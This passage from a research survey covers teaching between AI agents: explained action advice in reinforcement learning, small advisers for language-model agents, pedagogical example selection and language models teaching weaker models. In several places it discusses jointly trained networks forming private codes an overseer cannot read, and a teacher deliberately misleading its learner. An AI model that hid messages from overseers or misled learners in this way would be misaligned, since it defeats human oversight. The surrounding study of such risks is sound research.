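| Pacman | 10 | 10,000 | 5 |
| Robot football, two against two | 300 | 2,000 | 5 |
| Rescue, four rooms | 100,000 | 16,000 | 5 |
| Rescue, fourteen rooms | 100,000 | 16,000 | 3 |

Learners that received paths generally reached the teacher's level faster than learners that received advice alone under the same timing rules. In Pacman, ten explained suggestions were enough for a large improvement, partly because every game began in the same position and the learner could reuse them constantly. In football the gain was slight, which Guo and colleagues attributed to the simplicity of the task. The advice budget also lasted longer in football and the rescue missions, because learners that could reuse advice needed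 less of it. Nearly all the learners got worse when the budget ran out, but those with paths tended to recover sooner.

The fairest test of the paths compares them with three methods in which the learner remembers advice without the paths and reuses it when it returns to the same state. In Pacman and the fourteen-room mission, two of these methods eventually reached the best performance but took much longer than learning with the paths. The third did badly because it kept only advice that immediately raised the learner's estimate of future reward, and clearing rubble often doesn't raise that estimate right away.

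Another comparison used a teacher that learns, through reinforcement learning of its own, when to advise and when to do nothing. In the fourteen-room mission, learners given explained advice reached the teacher's level after about 6,000 episodes, compared with nearly 12,000 with learned timing. Learned timing took about 100 times as long to run, so Guo and colleagues ran it only once, and the exact ratio of episodes means little. The teacher's level was also modest, averaging 10 of the mission's 20 points, or one victim out of two.

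The budgets count suggestions, regardless of their length. An action with a nine-test path contains much more information than an action alone, so equal budgets allowed different amounts of communication. This matters mainly if the limit is on how much data the robots can send, rather than on how often the teacher may interrupt.

In the transfer test, all four versions of the method learned to handle rubble within 10,000 episodes, although their teacher had never seen any. Learners that started from scratch or from the teacher's network didn't consistently learn to handle it in that time. Guo and colleagues then removed the teacher and moved trained learners into the mission with rubble. Learners that checked their stored trees and explored wherever the old advice didn't apply performed better at first than learners without this check, and they learned faster under three of the four timing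 rules.

These experiments show that paths help a learner more than remembered actions do, but they don't show that the learner needs readable reasons. Liang and Cruz got a learner to reuse advice widely without giving it such reasons. They trained a network to turn the last 16 states into a list of numbers, so that situations in which the teacher acts alike get similar lists. The learner reused old advice whenever two lists were close enough. In the pole-balancing task, it reused advice about 28,000 times, compared with 18 times under exact matching, and it learned faster early in training. Some of that gain may come from the extra data on the teacher's behaviour used to train the network. Wrong advice still did harm in a test with the four-legged robot, as it did with other methods. A path also lets a learner or an overseer check the condition for reusing advice, which a similarity score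 does not.

### What an overseer can read in the learner's tree

Guo and colleagues designed the method with human learners in mind but didn't test it on people. A later study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that raw paths are not the best form for people.

An overseer can inspect the learner's stored tree to investigate what the teacher taught. If the engineer keeps digging in empty rooms, the overseer can look up whether the teacher advised it to do so, and for what reasons.

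However, the tree is a poor guide to what the learner will do. The learner also has a neural policy, which the tree doesn't describe, and this policy makes more of the decisions as training goes on. By the end, the tree is mostly a record of old advice. An overseer who took it for the learner's current policy could be badly wrong, especially if the learner had surpassed its teacher by finding a different strategy. Running VIPER again on the trained learner would be better, but the new tree would only approximate the learner's policy, and the learner wouldn't use it to make decisions.

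### Advice with conditions attached

The tasks of 2022 were small, and the teachers in them were networks trained for one game. Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, kept the idea of attaching reasons to advice but let the learner choose when to ask for it. Their adviser is a human expert in principle. After each round of training, the learner plays some test games and looks for the state in which it was least certain what to do. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

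H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s. Entropy is zero if the learner always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The learner then asks about the state where it is most uncertain, up to three times in the video game Kangaroo and up to five times in the video game Seaquest.

The expert replies with an action and, optionally, the conditions that justify it. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. Suppose the learner is unsure what to do when there are two divers to the left, the submarine is facing left and oxygen is low. The expert advises moving up and marks only "oxygen low" as relevant, so the learner can apply the advice wherever the divers are. A path through a tree also gives the conditions behind an action, but here the expert picks the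 relevant ones directly.

After 300,000 training steps in Seaquest, the learner averaged 110 points when the advice included conditions and 40 when it gave actions alone. In Kangaroo, the scores were 55 and 51. Golivand and colleagues also measured "policy fidelity", the share of rules for good play that the learner's policy obeys. In Seaquest, this was 75% with conditions, 44% with actions alone and 21% without advice. The language model GPT-5 wrote the rules, so the measure shows how closely the learner's policy matches them, not how faithfully an explanation describes the learner. The researchers also removed threats such as missiles from the games and did not report how much their own method's results varied between runs.

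Their learner's policy is a set of decision trees over named conditions such as "oxygen low", with no separate neural policy. This should make it easier to inspect than the learner in Guo and colleagues' experiments. But the method adds up the outputs of many trees, so there may be no single path through a tree that explains an action, and nobody tested whether people could understand the result.

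Advice can give the right condition for an action and still mislead a learner. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. Golivand and colleagues gave the learner a rule in advance, "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", and raised the estimated value of going up accordingly. The learner began to climb down ladders so that it could climb up again. The rule left out the purpose of climbing, which was to reach the baby at the top. Paths through a decision tree also give the conditions for an action but not its purpose, which is often what a person wants to know when they ask why.

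### Advice for language-model agents

By 2026, researchers were using advice to improve agents built on large language models. The company that owns such a model often doesn't let customers retrain it, so researchers train a smaller model to advise it. In this unusual arrangement, the agent that receives the advice, called the executor, is typically more capable than the adviser. The executor uses the advice to do the task but doesn't learn anything permanent, and only the adviser is trained.

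These systems revived the question of when to give advice. In *AdviSD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide, before each of the executor's responses, whether to give advice or abstain. In their example, an executor searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identification number when booking, so advice on the search would be correct but useless. Mistake correcting follows the same reasoning, but here the executor doesn't announce its intentions. During training, the adviser estimates how likely the executor's response was with and without the advice, and learns mainly from corrections to advice that clearly changed that likelihood.

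On a benchmark of multi-step tasks with software tools, an untrained adviser slightly lowered the executor's score, from 57.8% to 56.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 54.9% to 54.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the trained adviser, they scored 67.8% and 63.1%. When Agrawal and colleagues picked the same number of corrections at random, the scores were 62.9% and 60.6%, so the choice of corrections accounts for a good part of the gain. The advice is ordinary text, but the training rewards its effect on the task and doesn't require the adviser to give reasons.

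*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) gives the advice a fixed structure. The executor first attempts training tasks with known answers. A strong language model writes a note on each failure, and the program groups thousands of these notes into a list of specific fixes, called directives. The executor then tries every task with several general strategies. A labelling procedure uses the correct answers and the results of all the attempts to fill in a form with the advice that would have helped most. Finally, a small adviser learns to fill in the form from the task alone. For a shopping task, the form might specify a strategy, the expected effort and the options to select, such as the color green and size xx-large.

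With this advice, a commercial research agent met 56.6% of the grading criteria on a benchmark of 220 financial research questions, up from 52.9%. The same agent in its high-effort mode scored 56.0% and cost more ($1.81 per question, compared with $1.14). Each condition was run only once, so the difference between 56.6% and 56.0% is too small to interpret. The advice had a much clearer effect on a small executor in a simulated web shop, where perfect purchases rose from 3.8% to 23.2%.

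Koyluoglu also removed the parts of the form one at a time. In finance, the whole gain disappeared without the directives, which are general instructions such as covering every company named in the question. In the web shop, general instructions like "Inspect all option buttons" didn't help, but naming the exact button to click raised the score by almost 9 points out of 100. Koyluoglu suggests that a small model can't work out when general guidance applies. In a database task, most of the harm from advice came from directives that the executor followed where they didn't fit. The directives don't state when they apply. Adding conditions like "oxygen low" might have prevented some of these errors, though Koyluoglu didn't test this.

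The labelling procedure gives reason to be wary of explanations written after the fact. In a task involving long reports, a language model saw all the attempts and estimated how long the answer should be. Its estimate matched the length of the most successful answer in only 149 of 450 cases, and it tended to ask for longer answers than the ones that had worked. Koyluoglu replaced these estimates with the measured lengths. The choice of directives is harder to check, but the finance results show that the chosen directives were useful overall.

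An overseer can read every piece of this advice, which Koyluoglu counts as an advantage over methods that change the executor's weights. But the failures that prompted the instructions are in the training records, not in the form. The executor can also ignore the advice, so an overseer who reads "size: xx-large" knows what the adviser recommended but still has to check which button the executor clicked.

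## Making a neural teacher's examples readable to people

An overseer can read advice given in words, but when a teacher only shows examples, the overseer has to work out the lesson, and the learner may take the same examples to mean something different. A person teaching the word "dog" would show several breeds so that the learner doesn't think it means "dalmatian". In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) tried to get neural networks to choose examples as sensibly.

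Researchers usually train the teacher and learner networks together. The teacher receives a concept and picks an example, the learner guesses the concept, and the program adjusts both networks to make the guess more accurate. The guess can be accurate even if the example has nothing to do with the concept. In Milli and colleagues' illustration, a picture of a giraffe could come to mean "dog" and a hippo "siamese cat", as long as both networks used the same code. An overseer would then see pictures of unrelated animals followed by correct answers.

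### Coding tricks

Theorists of teaching have worked on a version of this problem since at least the 1990s. They study how few examples a teacher needs to convey any concept in a given collection. A teacher and learner who agree on a code in advance always need only one. They number the concepts and the possible examples, then use example 17 to mean concept 17. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) says a model of teaching should exclude such "unfair coding tricks" because they make the learner's task trivial.

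Excluding them is difficult. Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019) point out in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* that nobody has a general definition of collusion between teacher and learner. Most theorists use a test that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996. It requires correct labels, so the teacher can't label a giraffe as a dog. It also requires that once the learner has identified the concept, further correctly labelled examples don't change its answer.

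This second condition prevents a subtler trick, in which "a giraffe is not an example" means "dog" and "a hippo is not an example" means "siamese cat". Both statements are true of both concepts, so a learner that received both would have to answer "dog" and "siamese cat" at the same time.

Some arbitrary conventions still pass the test. Suppose that four rooms form a ring and rubble blocks two neighbouring ones. In a scheme equivalent to one that Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe, the teacher names one blocked room and the learner concludes that the next room clockwise is the other. If the teacher then names the second room, the learner's answer stays the same, so the pair passes. The pair needs only one example, while a learner without the convention needs two. But the teacher could just as well have meant the room on the other side, so an overseer who didn't know the convention couldn't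 tell from that one example which other room was blocked.

*Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (2026) and *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026) still use this test. Both study the kind of teaching that passes it with the fewest examples. That minimum applies to teachers that present all their examples at once. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2019) notes that theorists understand collusion less well when examples come one after another, which is how Milli and colleagues' networks teach.

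Part of the difficulty is that honest teaching also relies on a shared assumption, namely that the teacher chose its examples with care.

### How a helpful teacher chooses

The numbers 2, 2, 2 and the numbers 2, 18, 202 are both correct examples of even numbers. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, use them to show that correct examples can differ greatly in value, since a learner that saw only 2s would probably conclude that "even number" means "the number 2". Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe the choice of examples with two equations:

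T(e | c) ∝ L(c | e)ᵅ

L(c | e) ∝ T(e | c) · P(c)

T(e | c) is the probability that the teacher shows example e when teaching concept c. L(c | e) is the learner's belief in c after seeing e, P(c) is the learner's belief in c beforehand, and ∝ means "in proportion to". The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. When α is 0, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the concept. When α is 1, it picks each example in proportion to the belief that example produces, and when α is very high, it always picks the best one.

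Suppose there are only two pictures, a dalmatian and a poodle. The concept "dog" covers both and the concept "dalmatian" covers only the first, and the learner begins with a belief of 1/2 in each. A naive learner assumes that the teacher picks at random among the pictures that fit. A teacher of "dog" would then show the dalmatian half of the time, and a teacher of "dalmatian" always would. After seeing a dalmatian, the learner's belief in "dog" is therefore

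(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/3

After a poodle, the learner's belief in "dog" is 1, because a poodle fits only "dog". A teacher of "dog" with an exponent of 1 gives the dalmatian a weight of 1/3 and the poodle a weight of 1, so it shows the poodle 3/4 of the time. A learner that accounts for this assigns the dalmatian a probability of only 1/4 when the teacher is teaching "dog". If it sees a dalmatian, it lowers its belief in "dog" to (1/4) / (1/4 + 1) = 1/5.

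If the teacher and learner keep adjusting to each other, this belief falls to 1/7, then 1/9, and so on towards zero. Eventually a dalmatian always means "dalmatian" and a poodle always means "dog". The result is as efficient as a code, but a person can see the reason for it.

The equations alone don't rule out a teacher who always shows a giraffe for "dog". If the learner always reads the giraffe as "dog", each responds perfectly to the other and both equations hold. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that there are generally several solutions. They get a single one by specifying how the teacher chooses examples before any adjustment. In their experiments, the teacher starts by choosing correctly labelled examples at random.

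People seem to teach roughly as the equations predict. In one experiment, 18 students marked points to help somebody guess a rectangle's position. After an adjustment for area, 87% of the points they placed inside it were in the corners.

### Training the learner first

Milli and colleagues carried this starting point over to neural networks by replacing joint training with two steps.

1. Train the learner on random, true examples of each concept.
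2. Freeze the learner, so that training no longer changes it, and train the teacher to pick the examples that lead it to the right answer.

This corresponds to one round of the equations, with the frozen learner as the naive learner. The frozen learner can't adopt a new code, so the teacher has to rely on how it already interprets examples. For example, a learner trained on random points inside rectangles guesses only rectangles that contain all the points it has seen. The teacher could place a point anywhere, but a point outside the rectangle it is teaching would cause a wrong guess, so the teacher learns to keep its points inside and use the corners.

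The researchers tried four kinds of concept. For each, the teacher gave two examples, and the researchers compared its choices with a strategy people would find intuitive.

| Concept | Intuitive strategy | How closely the teacher followed it |
|---|---|---|
| A rectangle | Two opposite corners | Much closer to the corners than random or jointly trained choices |
| Lines with two typical lengths | One line of each typical length | Closer to the typical lengths than random or jointly trained choices |
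| Images with certain properties, such as "red" | Two images that share only those properties | 87% of the time, against 36% for random examples and 0% for joint training |
| A category of apes, parrots or cats | Two animals whose narrowest shared category is the concept | 100% of the time, against at most 20% for joint training |

In the third task, the images differed in size, colour, shape and border. To teach "red", the teacher showed a large red square without a border and then a small red circle with one.

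Joint training scored below random choice here, but the comparison favours random choice, which used only true examples of the concept. Two random red images share only their colour about 17% of the time. If two images were drawn from all 36 possible images, the chance that both would be red and share nothing else is only about 2%, so an arbitrary code should score close to zero.

In the rectangle task, the jointly trained learner also worked out the rectangle from two points, although the researchers could see no clear relation between the points and the rectangle. A learner can therefore use a message that an overseer can't interpret.

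### Teaching people with the same examples

Milli and colleagues then used the teacher's examples to teach people. In the first test, 60 people learned ten concepts, each a set of lines with two typical lengths. For each concept, half saw two random examples and half saw two the teacher had picked. Everyone then rated how likely each of five new lines was to belong, and got the concept right only if all five ratings fell on the correct side of the scale. The group that saw the teacher's examples got 18% of the concepts right on average, and the group that saw random examples got 8%. Random ratings would get about 3% right.

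The results varied a lot between people. The best person in the teacher's group got 70% right, compared with 20% for the best in the random group. Many people apparently assumed that each concept had a single typical length, so they thought lines with lengths between those of the two examples probably belonged to the concept.

In the second test, 80 people learned ten concepts that required one or two properties, such as "red". Forty saw random examples and forty saw the teacher's. Each person then sorted four new images per concept, two of which belonged. People who saw the teacher's examples got 76% right, compared with 71% for those who saw random ones. Guessing would give 50%. People tended to pay too much attention to colour.

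Both differences were statistically significant, so the tests show that the new method beats random examples. However, nobody in either test saw examples from a jointly trained teacher. The new method is surely easier for people to understand than such a teacher's private code, since hardly anyone would learn "dog" from a giraffe, but the size of that gain, which matters most for the argument, is unknown.

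### How well the argument holds up

Milli and colleagues argue that joint training makes examples unreadable, and their results support this. They also trained the learner on random examples first and then trained both networks together, but the examples were no more readable than with joint training from the start. Training the learner first evidently isn't enough if it can still change afterwards.

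Random examples may not teach a network to interpret examples as people do. The network learned from its training that lines have two typical lengths, whereas many people expected one. The teacher adapted to the network, so its examples suited people only to the extent that their expectations matched what the network had learned.

Training with a sensible learner also doesn't guarantee that the teacher will be sensible. A frozen network can have quirks that no person shares, and training rewards the teacher for exploiting them. The teacher had little opportunity to do this when it picked from a small set of simple images, but a teacher that could generate its own images would have far more.

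A strategy that looks intuitive may not help people much. In the task with image properties, the share of pairs that followed the intuitive strategy rose from 36% to 87%, but people's accuracy rose by only five percentage points.

Further rounds of training, in which the learner adapts to the teacher and the teacher adapts again, didn't make the examples more readable. The dog example suggests why. The teacher already prefers the poodle after one round. Later rounds strengthen that preference and lead the learner to draw firmer conclusions from it, which does little to help a person who doesn't know how the teacher chooses.

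Giving the teacher a better model of people would probably help more. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, examples selected with an explicit model of the human viewer improved people's predictions of an AI system's judgements. The equations also still describe human teachers well. In Ham, Zhao and colleagues' *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (2025), 151 people made necklaces to teach patterns that a learner could reuse. As the equations predict, their necklaces were simpler than random choice would produce, because a simple necklace has fewer alternative interpretations. In a second experiment with 295 people, simplicity helped the learners.

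### Demonstrations that reveal the goal

A demonstration can fit more than one goal. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022) illustrates this with a game in which an agent draws two balls. Orange then orange reaches goal 1, as does pink then orange, while orange then pink reaches both goal 1 and goal 2. A teacher trained to make its goal clear demonstrates goal 1 with pink then orange. It avoids orange then pink because that fits both goals, and orange then orange because the goal is still unclear after the first ball.

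The same team then used simulated robot arms with three blocks and 35 possible goals. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together, the blue one is further away, and the goal is to have blue next to green. If the teacher moves the blue block over to the green one, it may end up near the red one too. It is clearer to move the green block to the blue one.

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained a teacher to do this by making it guess its own goal from its own movements:

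P(g | d) ∝ P(g) · π(a₁ | s₁, g) · π(a₂ | s₂, g) · …

Here d is the demonstration, and each π is the probability that the teacher would take that action in that state if it were pursuing goal g. The teacher earns an extra reward when it reaches its goal and correctly guesses that goal. The researchers tested it in 500 situations where one demonstration could serve two different goals. An ordinary teacher's demonstrations of the two goals had the same result 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogical teacher.

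They gave some learners a similar reward for movements that revealed the learner's own goal. They call these learners pragmatic, although the learners have no model of how the teacher chooses, unlike the learner in Shafto and colleagues' equations. The results with 100 demonstrations per goal were as follows.

| Teacher | Learner | Teacher's goal inferred correctly | Success at reaching goals |
|---|---|---|---|
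| Ordinary | Ordinary | 30.9% | 50.2% |
| Pedagogical | Ordinary | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Ordinary | Pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% |
| Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% |

Changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher. Both changes mattered less when there were many demonstrations. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the ordinary teacher-learner pair reached goals 93.3% of the time and the best pair 97.1%.

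No people watched these demonstrations, and the teacher and learner could still have developed a different kind of private code. The teacher judges its movements by its own policy, so it could earn the extra reward by adding a characteristic wobble for each goal. The learner trains on the demonstrations it has interpreted correctly and could learn the wobbles from them, which might explain some of the improvement in goal inference. Wobbles can't explain the fall in ambiguity, because that measure depends on which goals the demonstrations achieve.

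### Learning from what the teacher left out

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, built a learner that does allow for the teacher's choice. At each step, the teacher looks at 20 random examples and picks the one that should bring the learner closest to the right answer. A naive learner simply adjusts to that example. The teacher-aware learner also compares it with the examples that the teacher passed over:

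new estimate = old estimate − ηg − 2βη²(g − ḡ)

Here g is the adjustment for the chosen example, and ḡ is the average adjustment over the available examples, weighted by how likely the teacher was to choose each. η is the step size, and β measures how strongly the learner assumes that the teacher chooses well. If β is 0, the last term disappears and the learner is naive.

The researchers tried both learners on numerical prediction, image classification and a task where the learner infers rewards on a map. The teacher-aware learner converged within 2,000 steps, while the naive one made only limited progress in most tasks. Some of this gain may come from larger adjustments, since the extra term adds to the ordinary step. But the term brought no benefit when the teacher chose at random, so larger adjustments can't fully explain the gain.

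Yuan and colleagues also asked people to teach a simpler map by repeatedly picking the most helpful of ten arrows. The teacher-aware learner did significantly better than the naive one on every map, though not as well as it did with a machine teacher.

This learner is harder to oversee than a naive one because it learns partly from the examples that the teacher rejected. A record of the chosen examples alone would not explain what the learner learned.

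### When nobody is teaching

A learner that looks for the intent behind an example may infer one where there is none. If a helpful teacher chose a picture of a dalmatian, the learner should lower its belief in "dog" to 1/5, but if somebody picked the picture at random, that belief should be 1/3.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied this risk for robots that learn what a person wants by watching the person. Let H₀ be a person who simply does the task and H₁ one who also tries to teach. R₀ is a robot that assumes H₀, and R₁ is a robot that assumes H₁. If U is the success that person and robot share, then

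U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The second holds because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ when paired with R₀, and the third holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. Failing to notice teaching is therefore never worse than assuming it when there is none.

They checked this with data from 60 people who moved through a grid where tiles of some colours cost points. Robots guessed from each person's route which colours were dangerous. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that assumed no teaching did slightly, but not significantly, better. About 30% of the people trying to teach behaved more like the model of someone simply doing the task. In simulations with that mixture, the robot that expected teaching was still 90% accurate, so the drop was too small to explain the result. People must also have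 differed from the model in other ways.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defend robots that look for intent. In their example, a person and a robot each add one block to a structure. One possible design needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. A person who ignored the robot would begin the first design at the side, but could begin the second either way. This has the same form as the dog example, with a block at the side in place of the dalmatian.

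If a robot that doesn't look for intent initially gives the first design probability b, a block at the side raises that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b). If b is 1/4, the bound is 0.4, so the robot still builds the second design and the person can't stop it. A robot that expects the person to consider how it will interpret the block takes a block at the side to mean the first design and a block on top to mean the second, whatever its initial belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning, which takes little computation, is optimal whenever each goal has a distinct signal that the person can give without any loss.

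They reply to Milli and Dragan that such a robot gives people more control because it responds more to their actions, even if its model of them is inaccurate. This argument is persuasive when the person knows what the signals mean. A person who doesn't might start the second design at the side, and the robot would complete the wrong one. The experiments were simulations without human participants, so they don't show how often this would happen. An overseer would also need to know the convention, because a block at the side looks like ordinary building to someone who doesn't.

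## Language models that teach other language models

A teacher that writes ordinary sentences doesn't need a private convention with the learner, so an overseer can at least read what it tells the learner. Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) ran an early experiment with such teachers in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* Their models are long out of date, but newer teachers still have to decide when and how to explain.

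### A limited number of explanations

Most of the tests used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend on several facts, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. On its own, the learner writes an explanation and then an answer. When the teacher helps, its explanation replaces the learner's, and the learner only answers. The teacher's explanation might mention how many children each man had, but it leaves out the answer. As with the advice budgets in action advising, the teacher can explain only a fixed share of the questions.

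Saha and colleagues first had teachers explain randomly chosen questions. The table compares learners that wrote all their own explanations with learners that received a teacher's explanation for every question. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Learner | Own explanations | Explanations from another model | Explanations from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | 58.5% | 63.0% (Flan-T5-XL) | 82.0% |
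| LLaMA-7B | 61.1% | 69.4% (LLaMA-65B) | 81.2% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 68.1% | 61.9% (Flan-T5-Large) | 87.8% |
| LLaMA-65B | 77.6% | 69.1% (LLaMA-7B) | 92.9% |

A learner model performed better with explanations from a model larger than itself and worse with explanations from a smaller one, because it had to use whatever explanation it received. Human explanations helped far more than any model's.

To choose questions more carefully, the teacher estimates how much each explanation would help:

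expected gain = P(right answer with the explanation) − P(right answer without it)

The teacher estimates the learner's chance of answering correctly, with and without help, by imitating the learner. Its prompt contains a few of the learner's earlier answers, with and without help, and it answers the new question as the learner would. If it estimates the learner's chance on the Genghis Khan question at 0.3 without help and 0.8 with help, the expected gain is 0.5. It would therefore explain this question before one where help would raise the chance from 0.90 to 0.95.

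When Flan-T5-XL taught Flan-T5-Large this way, explaining 20% of the questions raised accuracy by up to 7 points. Accuracy reached 71% when the teacher explained 40% of the questions, but fell to 63% when it explained all of them. Some of the teacher's explanations were wrong, and many of those came last in the ranking.

However, the teacher had the answer key when it made these estimates. When it relied on its own answers instead, explaining 20% of the questions raised the learner's score by up to 2 points, or up to 5 points when LLaMA-65B taught LLaMA-7B. These smaller gains are a better measure of how much the teacher's model of the learner helps, because a teacher with the key could just give the learner the answers.

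To tailor the wording, Saha and colleagues showed the teacher cases in which a human explanation had changed the learner's answer from wrong to right, alongside the learner's own failed explanation. The teacher then wrote new explanations in the same style. This added about 2 points, but the difference was not statistically significant, even with LLaMA-65B as the teacher (p = 0.09).

The explanations also helped with questions that the teacher never explained. In each of five rounds, LLaMA-65B explained two questions, and the researchers added the questions and their explanations to LLaMA-7B's prompt. LLaMA-7B's accuracy on other questions rose from 55% to 61.6%, compared with 59% when the prompt contained questions and answers but no explanations. When the prompt contained LLaMA-7B's own explanations, adding more examples lowered its accuracy. LLaMA-7B's weights never changed, so the benefit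 lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt.

When the teacher deliberately gave the learner misleading explanations, starting with the questions where they would do the most harm, the learner's performance fell to chance.

A helpful explanation can also be false without any intent to mislead. One example question in the prompts is whether Albany, Georgia, will reach 100,000 inhabitants before Albany, New York. The teacher's explanation gives Albany, New York, a population of 328,058, about three times the real figure, and the learner correctly answers no. An overseer who judged the explanation by the learner's success would miss the error.

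### Guessing what the learner doesn't know

Saha and colleagues told their teacher model to imitate the learner. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied how language models choose a lesson when they aren't told how.

In one task, a learner moves down a network of circles, collecting the points in each circle it passes. It knows only some of the connections and takes the best route it knows. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's route, then reveals one connection to help the learner do better next time.

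The learner's route gives the teacher clues about what the learner knows. In one example from the instructions, the learner finishes in a circle worth 1 point, although its previous circle also connects to one worth 3. It would have used that connection if it had known about it. Inferring knowledge from behaviour in this way is called inverse planning. It resembles the reasoning in Shafto and colleagues' account of teaching, except that here the teacher interprets the learner's choice.

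An ideal teacher, which Harootonian and colleagues call the Bayes-Optimal Teacher, combines these clues with the possible gains:

U(x) = Σ P(K | route) · [V(K + x) − V(K)]

K is one set of connections that the learner might know, and P(K | route) is the probability of that set given the learner's route. V(K) is the highest score the learner can reach with that knowledge, and V(K + x) is the highest it can reach after the teacher reveals connection x. The bracket is the gain from the lesson, and the sum averages this gain over every set K the learner might know.

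Suppose connection B leads to the richest circle, but the learner can only get to B through another connection, C. Revealing B gains 5 points if the learner knows C and nothing if it doesn't. Revealing connection A gains 3 points either way.

Before seeing the route, the teacher thinks it equally likely that the learner does or doesn't know C. A learner without C would certainly have taken the observed route. A learner with C would usually have found a better one, and would have taken this route only if it was missing other connections too, say with probability 1/4. The probability that the learner knows C is therefore

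(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1) = 0.2

The expected gain from B is 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is less than 3, so the Bayesian teacher reveals A. A teacher that considers only rewards reveals B, because B ends at the circle with the largest reward.

Harootonian and colleagues tested twelve language models on 20 networks and their mirror images. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, o1-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Next 80B. They checked which of several rules best predicted each model's choices. The rules included the Bayes-Optimal Teacher, weaker Bayesian teachers, and a rule that picks the connection whose two ends are worth the most.

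The Bayes-Optimal Teacher fitted most of the language models best, but other rules fitted a larger share of the runs by o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. People were more divided in an earlier study with the same task, with some reasoning about the learner and others following the rewards.

In that earlier study, people taught better when they first had to mark three connections that the learner probably didn't know, and the improvement lasted after the exercise stopped. The language models also marked sensible connections, but they didn't reliably teach better afterwards. Several taught worse, especially after a different exercise in which they marked the connections with the largest rewards.

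Such prompts may still help language models. Most of the models already scored close to the ideal without them, which left little room for improvement. The instructions also contain a mistake. In one of the two worked examples for the first exercise, the learner crosses a connection that the network doesn't have.

### What a good fit proves

The fit shows that the models' choices resemble the results of inverse planning, but not how the models arrived at them. In the example with A and B, a teacher that ignored the route would leave the probability of C at 1/2 and put the expected gain from B at 2.5, and it would still reveal A.

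Comparing the rules over many networks reduces this problem but can't remove it. Harootonian and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have learned an elaborate shortcut that maps routes and rewards to good lessons, without representing the learner's knowledge. The models' high scores aren't separate evidence either, because the scoring formula uses the Bayes-Optimal Teacher's estimates of each lesson's value.

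They suggest harder tests, such as networks designed to defeat shortcuts and learners that behave in unfamiliar ways. A learner that picks its routes at random would be a good case. A teacher that knew this should stop treating the route as a clue, whereas one with a fixed shortcut would probably keep doing so.

The difference matters to an overseer because a shortcut that works for ordinary learners may fail for an unusual one. The models' written reasons might offer some evidence, but the study scored only the last connection each model named.

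### Writing the model of the learner down

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Teaching the Harness*, compared a teacher that built an explicit model of the learner with a teacher that had none. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 taught DeepSeek-V4-Flash to work inside a harness, the software that gives a language model its tools and limits how many steps it can take. The tasks included renaming files, repairing code and restocking an inventory, and the learner had at most ten rounds of tool use for each.

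The first teacher recorded the learner's successes and failures and wrote hypotheses about their causes, each with a confidence level and supporting evidence. If a restocking task failed, for example, the learner might have misread the instructions, overlooked an item or run out of steps. To find out, the teacher could set the same task with different numbers of items.

It then wrote short pieces of advice, called skills, and kept only those that raised the learner's success on practice tasks. The second teacher saw the same kinds of failures, and its skills had to pass the same test, but it formed no hypotheses and ran no experiments.

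The clearest example comes from a smaller pair of models, with Qwen3-14B teaching Qwen3-8B. The first teacher found that the learner could restock two items but failed with five or more, so it advised fetching all the stock levels in a single query. The second teacher advised checking the items one by one. On new inventory tasks, the learner succeeded 91.7% of the time with the first teacher's skills, 8.3% of the time with no skills, and 0% of the time with the second teacher's skills.

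The difference was smaller in the main experiment. Over four runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 86.5% of the time with the first teacher's skills, 81.0% with the second's and 75.0% without either. The first teacher did better in every run, but its lead ranged from 0.8 percentage points (one attempt out of 120) to 10. Its lead was largest in file and inventory tasks, where the learner had to search thoroughly or save steps. Both teachers helped in arithmetic, where the second did slightly better.

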